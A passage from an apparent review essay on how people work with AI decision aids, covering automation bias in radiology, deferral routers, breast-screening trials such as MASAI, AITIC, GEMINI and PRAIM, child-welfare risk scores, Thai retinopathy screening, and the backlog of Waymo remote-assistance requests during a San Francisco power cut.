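Wrong predictions can sway people much more than they did in either of these experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

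These figures show that experience reduces automation bias without removing it, but they probably do not predict results in a real clinic. The product was fictitious, its suggestions were wrong on 30% of the later cases, and a wrong BI-RADS rating does not always mean a missed cancer.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the marks. With so few readings, this is weak evidence that false marks don't sway experts, especially given the mammogram results.

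Warnings may not help much either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether a reader and a model will catch each other's errors. The Michigan figures show both problems. On the 107 conditions with good scores, the model was right 91% of the time, and clinicians improved from 76% alone to 81% when they saw every score, about a third of the way to the model's accuracy. On the 28 conditions with bad scores, the model was right 10% of the time, and clinicians fell from 62% to 50%, about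 a quarter of the way to the model's accuracy, so they gave bad scores nearly as much weight as good ones. The radiologists in the Collab-CXR collection likewise gained little from seeing the model's output.

### Rare errors and lopsided piles

A reviewer's accuracy also depends on the other cases she reviews. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research on the prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets make up about a tenth or less of what they look at. Researchers have found this effect in laboratory searches, among newly trained airport screeners and in breast screening.

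If a model is 95% accurate, only one in 20 of its answers is wrong. A reviewer who checks a random sample of them is therefore looking for rare errors and may underestimate the error rate.

Routers change how common a condition is among the cases a reviewer sees. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a radiologist may shift her threshold without noticing if a triage tool concentrates cancers in her list. To measure how much routers can concentrate a rare condition, Pesenti and colleagues trained three on chest X-rays, 3.2% of which showed a collapsed lung, and set each to defer a tenth of all cases. The routers deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, collapsed lungs would make up roughly 12% to 16% of the reviewer's cases, four or five times the usual share.

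To test how an uneven mix of cases affects people's accuracy, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 online participants to classify 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without feedback. Some participants saw an even mix, and others saw a mix with 90% of one kind. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% when half the galaxies were smooth, 62% when 90% were, and 79% when only 10% were. The pattern was the same for galaxies that were not smooth, so people did worse on whichever kind was common. This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, in which people do worse on the rare kind.

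The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix. After a long run of identical answers, some switched because the other answer seemed due, and in the lopsided piles these switches were wrong more often after longer runs. In a hospital, this would cause false alarms if most deferred cases were healthy. But a radiologist knows that most mammograms show no cancer, so she has less reason to expect an even mix than a volunteer looking at galaxies. The prevalence effect seems a more likely danger in screening, where researchers have observed it directly.

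### Skill after a period of routine AI use

A person who takes over deferred cases needs to work well without the model, and regular use of the model might erode that skill. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI programs mark suspected polyps on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) started the debate with a study that *Augmentation or erosion?* also reviews. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

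A before-and-after comparison cannot separate lost skill from other changes over the same months, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, recommends caution for now.

A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

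| Examinations that found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate changed significantly after AI. However, the trial was too small to rule out a substantial fall. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, slightly smaller than the fall in the Polish study.

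The two studies also measured different things, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might fade once doctors stop using AI. Even if they are right, this offers little reassurance about hospitals that use a router, because their staff would keep switching between cases with and without the model's help, as the Polish doctors did.

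### Routers that track a changing reviewer

Reviewers' performance also changes over a single day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms with a specificity of 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. An ordinary router learns a reviewer's average accuracy and applies it all day.

The router proposed by Mou and colleagues compares the model's chance of being right with the reviewer's chance at that moment. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right about a case, and the reviewer is right about similar cases 95% of the time when fresh and 85% when tired. The router should send her the case when she is fresh and otherwise use the model's answer.

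The router has two versions. The simpler one learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a working session, such as the tenth case of the day. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. With each new case, the network receives the image and a record of whether the reviewer got the most recent deferred case right. It has no such record for cases the model kept, because the reviewer never saw them.

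Mou and colleagues first tested this on small everyday photographs, with simulated reviewers based on three real people whose accuracy had changed over a labelling session. The recurrent router raised the whole system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% with the first simulated reviewer, from 91.5% to 93.7% with the second and from 93.9% to 94.8% with the third. They then replayed the 200 answers each person had given and found similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance.

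Most of the benefit came from learning the usual timetable. When the researchers withheld all feedback on the reviewer's answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered somewhat more when a reviewer departed from her usual pattern. It raised accuracy by 0.58 points when one simulated reviewer's own accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points.

Only the replayed answers in these tests came from real people, who were labelling photographs without a router. For chest X-rays, the researchers simulated a radiologist who tires over the week. They based the pattern on a published study of trainees and exaggerated it to make differences between methods easier to see. The average AUC rose from 0.792 to 0.836, but this is weak evidence of how much a real department would gain. Mou and colleagues say the method needs validation with clinicians before any high-stakes use.

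The method also assumes that only the reviewer changes. If a new scanner made images harder for both the reviewer and the model, the router would register more reviewer mistakes and might defer fewer cases, even if the model had deteriorated more than the reviewer had. A router that rarely defers also gets too little feedback to detect when a tired reviewer has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check.

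### What to show the reviewer, and when

The evidence supports hiding the model's answer in deferred cases. Clinicians in Michigan made more correct diagnoses when the misleading scores were hidden, and reviewers of wildlife photographs did best when they saw only the deferral message. There is much less reason to hide every answer, because visible scores improved treatment decisions in Michigan where the scores were mostly right. That benefit would shrink if a shift in the data made the scores less accurate.

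A system can also show several possible answers instead of one. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) cites a randomized trial by Cresswell and colleagues that compared conformal prediction sets, which grow when the model is less certain, with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets. The trial supports varying the set size, but it doesn't show that a set is better than no answer on a deferred case. After a shift in the data, the sets may also contain the right answer less often than the guaranteed rate.

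Explaining deferrals once at the start is not enough, so their wording needs care. The Michigan clinicians had confirmed what a deferral meant and had to rate every condition in the survey, including those without a score, yet they still missed more treatments. Jabbour and colleagues propose formal training. The effect was smaller among people who had used such tools before, which is consistent with the idea that training would help, but nobody has tested it.

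Another untested option is to hide all of a patient's scores whenever one is unreliable, so that no condition stands out. However, this would discard a lot of useful information. The 28 hidden scores in Michigan belonged to 23 patients, and hiding everything for those patients would have removed another 41 scores, most of which were right. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that deferred cases may be an unusual mix. This would take almost no effort, but they did not test it either.

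A hospital can ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the model's answer. This is meant to prevent anchoring, or sticking too closely to the first information received. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who notices a suspicious outline but dismisses it because the AI gave the lesion a low score. It also reports that radiologists in MASAI, a randomized trial of breast screening, read each examination before they saw the program's marks. MASAI compared an entire AI-supported procedure with ordinary double reading, so it can't show how much reading the examinations first helped.

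Looking at the case first is probably not enough to keep clinicians from being swayed by a model's errors. The Michigan clinicians reviewed each patient's details before they saw any scores, and the wrong scores still lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 10 points. But they did not have to commit to an answer before seeing the scores, and doing so might have made them harder to sway. Recording a first answer takes extra time, but it would let the hospital see how often staff change a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing the model's output, and whether they are getting worse at working alone.

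## Prospective trials in breast screening

A survey can show how clinicians respond to a deferral, but finding out what happens to patients requires a prospective trial, in which researchers fix the routing rule in advance and apply it to new patients. The largest trials of this kind are in breast screening.

About 2.1 million women a year attend screening in the UK, and fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer, according to the Xinhua report *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026). Radiologists therefore spend most of their reading time on normal images, so there is a lot of work to save. Double reading is a strong standard of comparison, but *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of only about 70% for the German programme in 2011–2016.

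Screening programmes also find out later what they missed, because some women are diagnosed before their next screen is due. Not all of these interval cancers are reading errors. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports estimates that 20–30% of them could have been spotted on the previous mammogram. Interval cancers are rare, so a trial needs a very large number of women to detect a difference.

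### MASAI: one reader or two

The MASAI trial randomized 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Under the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, which the researchers expected to be about a tenth of the total. Radiologists were also to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

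Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
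|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, and the small rise in recalls could be due to chance.

### Why a 12% reduction is not established

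The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time.

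MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method could be worse by more than a set margin. The researchers had set the margin at 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 18%, so the trial narrowly succeeded. If both groups had had about 88 interval cancers, the interval would have run from roughly 0.74 to 1.35, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority.

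Many accounts present the 12% reduction as a proven benefit. ecancer reports that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) calls the reduction clinically relevant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly describes it as nonsignificant. If the true reduction were 12%, a trial with these rates would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

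There were fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 compared with 89) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59). The same caution applies to these differences, which Gommers and colleagues present only descriptively.

The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but easy to misread. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected plus interval, that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Randomization should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more, because it had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the increase comes from extra detections that were not matched by a drop in interval cancers.

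Some of those extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening round. Others might never have caused harm, which is known as overdiagnosis. The results in Hernström and colleagues suggest that overdiagnosis is not the main explanation, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and about half of the other 23 were high-grade. The next screening round should help to settle the question, because fewer cancers should remain to be found then if AI support detects them earlier.

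### Selection and marks in one package

MASAI is strong evidence that a screening service can drop the second reader for most women without a large loss, provided that it adopts the whole procedure. It doesn't show what the selection contributed, because the radiologists also saw the risk scores and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies). They also knew which procedure each woman was in.

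Removing one reader can't easily explain why the remaining one found more cancers. The AI's marks are a likelier cause. An earlier study at a hospital in Córdoba, Spain (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*), kept two readers for every woman and showed both of them the AI's output. According to figures extracted by Sossavi and colleagues, detection was 9.0 per 1,000 with this support and 5.8 without, while recalls were 6.1% and 5.4%. The study compared different periods, so differences between the women may account for part of the gap.

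The pooled results in the review fit the same explanation. Triage left detection almost unchanged, with a ratio of 1.02 (0.98 to 1.07), and cut the number of initial readings by 44–70%. Most of the triage studies replayed past decisions that radiologists had made without any AI marks. In two studies that only displayed the AI's output, the pooled ratio was 1.31, with a very wide interval (0.90 to 1.91).

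Selection may still have improved the reading itself. A radiologist who knows that an examination is in the top tenth may look harder, as people did with the deferred wildlife photographs. To separate the effects, a trial would need a third group in which two radiologists read every image with the AI's marks. If radiologists found no more cancers in that group than in the triage group, the second readings that MASAI saved would have been redundant.

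### AITIC: leaving most images unread

The AITIC trial, at the same hospital in Córdoba, went further by testing a strategy in which nobody reads the low-risk images. It included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast* (2026) reports the results.

AITIC put each woman's images through two strategies in parallel, so it had no separate control group. In one, two radiologists read every examination independently without AI, and BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a copy of the trial's registration, specifies that they did not confer. In the other, examinations that Transpara scored below 8 counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

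The second strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard reading, an increase of 15.2% (confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%).

It also recalled more women, 5.5% compared with 4.8%. Allegretto wrongly states in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, a trade report, that this result achieved noninferiority. According to the trial's abstract, the recall rate was 14.8% higher (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%) and "was not noninferior". AITIC therefore fell short on one of its three main outcomes.

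For every 1,000 women screened, there were about seven extra recalls and one extra cancer found. In standard reading, about 48 recalls per 1,000 women found 6.3 cancers, or one for every seven or eight recalls. The extra recalls therefore found cancer about as often as the usual ones. A service might accept them, but it would need the staff and appointments to follow them up.

The results depended on the type of image. With ordinary digital mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several exposures, detection and recall rates stayed about the same while the number of readings fell by 65.5%.

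### Cancers in images that nobody reads

A service that left low-risk images unread would learn about the cancers in them only when they caused symptoms or appeared at a later screen. In the paired design, radiologists in the standard strategy read these images and find some of the cancers straight away. If they recall a woman whose image has a score of 4 and she is diagnosed with cancer, the researchers can count the cancer as a miss for the AI strategy.

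If those radiologists also miss the cancer, neither strategy finds it at the time. It may surface later, and the researchers can then use the score to establish that the AI strategy would have left the image unread. With enough follow-up, a paired trial can therefore identify most of the cancers that matter. It also compares both strategies on the same women, so chance differences between groups do not affect the comparison.

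The paired design cannot provide a separate interval cancer rate for each strategy. If only the standard readers find a woman's cancer, she receives treatment, so nobody learns whether it would have become an interval cancer or stayed harmless until the next round. MASAI measures the rate for each strategy because it randomized women into groups, and each woman had only one kind of screening.

The 15.2% increase is also a net figure. A strategy that finds 30 extra cancers and loses none has the same total as one that finds 50 and loses 20, though the second would be harder to defend to the 20 women. A rough estimate of the split is possible from the confidence interval. If *b* is the number of cancers that only the AI strategy found, *c* the number that only standard reading found, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ the totals for each strategy, a standard formula for paired data gives

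variance of ln(*N*₁/*N*₂) ≈ (*b* + *c*)/(*N*₁*N*₂).

The detection rates imply that the AI strategy found about 227 cancers and standard reading about 197, so *b* − *c* is about 30. For an interval as narrow as the reported one, *b* + *c* has to be about 70. Roughly 50 cancers were therefore found only by the AI strategy and roughly 20 only by standard reading.

Those 20 cancers are about a tenth of the number that standard reading found. Some may have been in images that radiologists read with AI support but did not think warranted a recall, so at most about 20 of the cancers that standard reading caught were in unread images. The estimate also assumes that the researchers calculated their interval in roughly this way.

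One objection to the replays does not apply to AITIC. Radiologists in its AI strategy actually read a list without most of the normal images, so their results include any effect this had on their judgement.

### GEMINI: a second look at what only the AI flagged

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple*, returned to Aberdeen, where the software upgrade had disrupted Mia's scores. Their GEMINI study covered 10,889 women who attended between February and October 2023. Every examination went through the usual double reading and arbitration, in which nobody could see Mia's output.

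Mia's output was used only when it favoured recall and the human readers had decided against it. This happened for 1,345 women (12.4%). A panel of two or three senior readers reviewed those examinations, with Mia's regions of interest outlined, and recalled 55 women. Eleven of the 55 had cancer, which was invasive in seven cases. Routine reading had already found cancer in 106 other women.

There is good evidence that the selection worked. The 1,345 women had already been through double reading, yet the panel found cancer in 8.2 per 1,000 of them, not far below the 9.7 per 1,000 that routine reading found among all the women. If cancer had been as common among all the cleared examinations, routine reading would have missed about 85 cancers, which is hard to believe. The outlines probably also helped the panel find cancers, as did its instructions to recall women even for subtle changes. Four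 of the 11 cancers had already gone to arbitration, which means that the earlier readers had disagreed or had doubts and the final decision had been wrong.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish paired trial with 55,581 women, provides some support from a larger sample. Sossavi and colleagues list 4.84 cancers detected per 1,000 women when AI acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists, compared with 4.50 for the radiologists alone. The recall rate was also higher with AI, at 3.1% compared with 2.93%.

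The panel overruled Mia on 1,290 of the 1,345 examinations. In more than half of those, comparison with earlier mammograms showed no notable change. Mia did not use earlier mammograms, so a version that did might send fewer cases to the panel.

An extra reading adds work, so GEMINI's main proposal also drops the second human reading when the first reader and Mia agree that a woman needs no recall. In the simulation, this combination still found all the extra cancers, left the recall rate almost unchanged (0.8% lower) and reduced the number of readings by 31% with one person on the panel, 25% with two and 19% with three. The actual panels had two or three members, so 19% to 25% is more realistic. These savings are simulated, and nobody knows whether first readers would behave differently if they were usually the only human to see an image.

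Some examinations never got as far as selection. Images from 4,992 women did not reach Mia because a computer session timed out after 30 minutes of inactivity. Another 1,260 examinations, 10.4% of those that could have gone through, fell outside Mia's intended use. If a service gave all 1,260 a normal double reading, a 31% saving would fall to about 28%.

### The three rules compared

MASAI and AITIC select cases by the model's score alone, while GEMINI's proposal selects them by disagreement between the model and a person. The results in the table come from different countries, programs and standards of double reading, so they cannot be used to rank the selection rules.

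| | MASAI | AITIC | GEMINI, main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers if the model sees low risk | One, who sees the score | None | One, who does not see the model's output |
| Human readers otherwise | Two, with marks | Two, with AI support | Two, or a panel if only the model is suspicious |
| Change in number of readings | −44.2% | −63.6% | −19% to −31% (simulated) |
| Change in cancers found | +29% | +15.2% | +10.4% |
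| Change in women recalled | +8% (not significant) | +14.8% | −0.8% (partly simulated) |
| Interval cancer results | Yes, over two years | No | Not yet |

The rules differ most when the model fails. Suppose a change to the machines lowers the scores, and ten cancers that double reading would have caught now look low-risk. Nobody would see them under AITIC's rule, while one radiologist would under MASAI's. In the earlier Aberdeen study the first reader caught 86% of the cancers found at screening, so MASAI's radiologist might catch eight or nine of the ten, or fewer if the low score reassures her. GEMINI's first reader would have about the same chance of catching them, without a low score to reassure her, and any woman she wanted to recall would still get a second reader.

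### Trials on stable equipment

None of the three trials tested a change to the machines. MASAI used one type of mammography machine, according to ecancer. AITIC took place at one hospital on Hologic machines, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, another copy of the registration, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. Both trials used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, so they tested the same product.

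In GEMINI, de Vries and colleagues paused all changes to the machines and their software while the study ran, because such changes had previously made Mia unreliable in Aberdeen. This was sensible for the women and for the study, but it meant GEMINI did not test Mia under those changes.

GEMINI included a small, accidental test of using Mia with newer software without recalibrating it. The manufacturer had recommended recalibration before the start, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the researchers used thresholds from the earlier study. By then the machines ran software version 1.10, newer than the versions 1.7 and 1.8 on which the Aberdeen researchers had seen the jump. Mia recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% before. De Vries and colleagues suggest that either natural variation or a software change caused the difference. Either way, the drift was modest, so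 a new software version does not always shift the scores as much as the upgrade to 1.8 did.

The trials therefore show that selective human reading can work, including on new patients, as long as a given score still indicates the same risk of cancer. They provide less evidence about brittleness because they did not measure how many cancers a router would miss in the weeks between an upgrade and its discovery.

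A larger British trial, EDITH, could fill part of that gap. It began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, and 张 reports that it should eventually include nearly 700,000 women, with at least one radiologist still reading every image. The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts the number of sites at 30. With that many sites, some machines will probably need upgrades before the trial ends. If the researchers log the date of each upgrade, they could compare scores, recalls and interval cancers before and after it.

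## Selected human review in systems already in use

GEMINI paused its upgrades for a study, but a service in ordinary use can't. The service's inputs shift, its staff develop habits, and its queries sometimes arrive all at once. Observing it shows how selected review performs under these conditions. Such observation usually lacks a fair comparison group, because nobody assigned cases to the system at random.

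### Alerts and "normal" tags in German breast screening

The largest study of this kind is PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. From July 2021 to February 2023, it followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites, which used mammography machines from five manufacturers. PRAIM used a later version of the model from the German decision-referral replay, and some of the paper's authors worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

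Radiologists still read every image. The software tagged the least suspicious ones "normal" in the worklist. If it scored an image as highly suspicious, the radiologist first read the image without further help. The software showed an alert, with the suspicious area marked, only if she judged the image unsuspicious. She could then change her mind or reject the alert.

| AI group: 260,739 women | Number |
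|---|---|
| Images the software scored as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alerts shown because a radiologist had judged the image unsuspicious | 2,233 |
| Alerts accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled as a result | 541 |
| Cancers diagnosed | 204 |

There was one cancer for every 11 alerts. About 38% of the recalls that followed an accepted alert found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. The paper states that radiologists would have missed all 204 cancers without the alerts. This is probably a little too strong, because two radiologists read each image and suspicion from either one leads to a consensus conference, so the other reader may have caught some of them.

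Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer, and the researchers expect to need two to three years of follow-up to find out.

The software tagged 56.7% of all images as normal. Radiologists found 45 cancers among them, 1.6% of all the cancers in the study. Of these, 20 were in the AI group (13 per 100,000 tagged images) and 25 were in the control group (23 per 100,000). The tag may have reassured some radiologists who should have looked more closely. But they recalled slightly more of the women with tagged images in the AI group (12.3 per 1,000, compared with 10.8), which doesn't look like carelessness, and with so few cancers, the difference in the number found could be due to chance.

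The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged images, as in AITIC. The AI group's advantage in cancer detection would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and its recall rate would have been 15% below the control group's. Like the German replay, this calculation leaves out cancers that the radiologists missed.

During PRAIM, the software could change as it would in normal use, and Vara updated the underlying models three times. Vara had set the thresholds to tag 60% of images as normal and trigger alerts for 1.5%. The actual figures were 56.7% and 1.5%, so there was no large overall drift like the one in Aberdeen. But a few bad weeks after an update could easily go unnoticed in an average over 20 months.

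### How radiologists shaped the comparison

Radiologists chose for each image whether to use the AI-supported viewer. If at least one of the two readers used it, the image counted towards the AI group.

The radiologists could see the "normal" tags before choosing a viewer. Some read all the tagged images in the AI-supported viewer, then used their usual software for the rest. They switched because marks made in one viewer didn't display properly in another at consensus conferences, and for part of the study the AI-supported viewer couldn't enlarge all four images together. Their choices left the control group with more of the suspicious images and more cancers to find.

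To correct for this, the researchers estimated the probability *e* that an image would be read in the AI-supported viewer, given the team of radiologists and whether the image had a "normal" tag. They used overlap weighting, which weights each image in the AI group by 1 − *e* and each image in the control group by *e*.

Suppose a team reads 1,000 tagged images and 1,000 others, and uses the AI-supported viewer for 90% of the tagged images and 40% of the others. The tagged images contain no cancers and the others contain ten, all of which the team finds, and the software has no effect. The AI group then has 4 cancers in 1,300 images (3.1 per 1,000) and the control group has 6 in 700 (8.6 per 1,000), so the software looks harmful. After weighting, each group has the equivalent of 90 tagged images and 240 others, and both have 7.3 cancers per 1,000. A team that always used the AI-supported viewer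 would get a weight of zero, because it would have no control images to compare.

In PRAIM, the weighting changed the results a great deal.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Women recalled, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

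The teams that used the software most must have recalled more women even without it, because the tags can't explain the reversal in recalls. The AI group had more tagged images, which rarely lead to recalls, so correcting for the tags alone would have made its recall rate look even higher.

Weighting corrects only for the differences it includes. Among images without a "normal" tag, 3.7% were highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group, and the weights didn't include this difference directly. Differences between teams may explain it, in which case the weighting corrects for it. As a check, the researchers applied their method to a placebo intervention that should have had no effect. The estimated effect was 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

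The weighted increase in detection has a confidence interval of 5.7% to 30.8%, so it probably isn't all bias. However, the increase was one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 0.6 of that was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, which could be due to chance, whereas most of the extra cancers in MASAI were invasive.

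### Child-welfare staff who saw wrong scores

PRAIM provides little evidence about how people respond when a system is faulty. Researchers studied this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide which ones to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw wrong scores for some families.

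*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This is more encouraging than the Michigan experiment, in which clinicians gave bad scores nearly as much weight as good ones. One plausible reason is that the child-welfare staff also had information from the caller and county records, so a faulty calculation didn't affect everything they knew.

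The study doesn't show that the staff's decisions were right. The corrected score is only an estimate of risk, and if staff decide not to investigate a call, what happened to the child may remain unknown. Staff also saw a score for every family, so the study doesn't test whether a router would have picked out the faulty scores.

### Refused photographs in Thai eye clinics

In Germany and Pennsylvania, a person already looked at every case, whereas the system used in Thai clinics to screen people with diabetes for eye disease sent some patients elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied this system, a Google model, at 11 clinics in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Nurses photographed patients' retinas, and the model graded the photographs immediately but rejected those it classified as too poor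 to grade.

In the first six months, the model rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Poor lighting caused much of the trouble. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim or blurred. The procedure was to refer patients with rejected images to a specialist, which could mean travelling to another hospital and taking a day off work. Nurses were frustrated when the model rejected photographs they could read themselves.

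Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later tested the model prospectively at nine Thai sites in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*. They found it about as accurate as the retina specialists who reread the images, so its accuracy was not the main obstacle.

In a benchmark, withholding an answer on a bad image can only improve the accuracy of the remaining answers, but in these clinics each refusal was also a burden, mostly on the patient. Referral to a specialist was also an expensive way to deal with poor images caused by a bright room, because each referral resolves only one patient's case and darkening the room could prevent many refusals.

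### Robotaxis in a power cut

A shared cause can also make many queries arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask remote staff to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and then a backlog.

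Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., their requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume, and staff took longer to answer. Cars wait for the answer, so some stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Waymo notes that traffic or other routine causes accounted for some of these. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, while at least 63 required someone to retrieve the car, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

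The backlog affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo car blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency warns that it can't use its records to separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. The records also probably omit many incidents, because staff were busy with the emergency.

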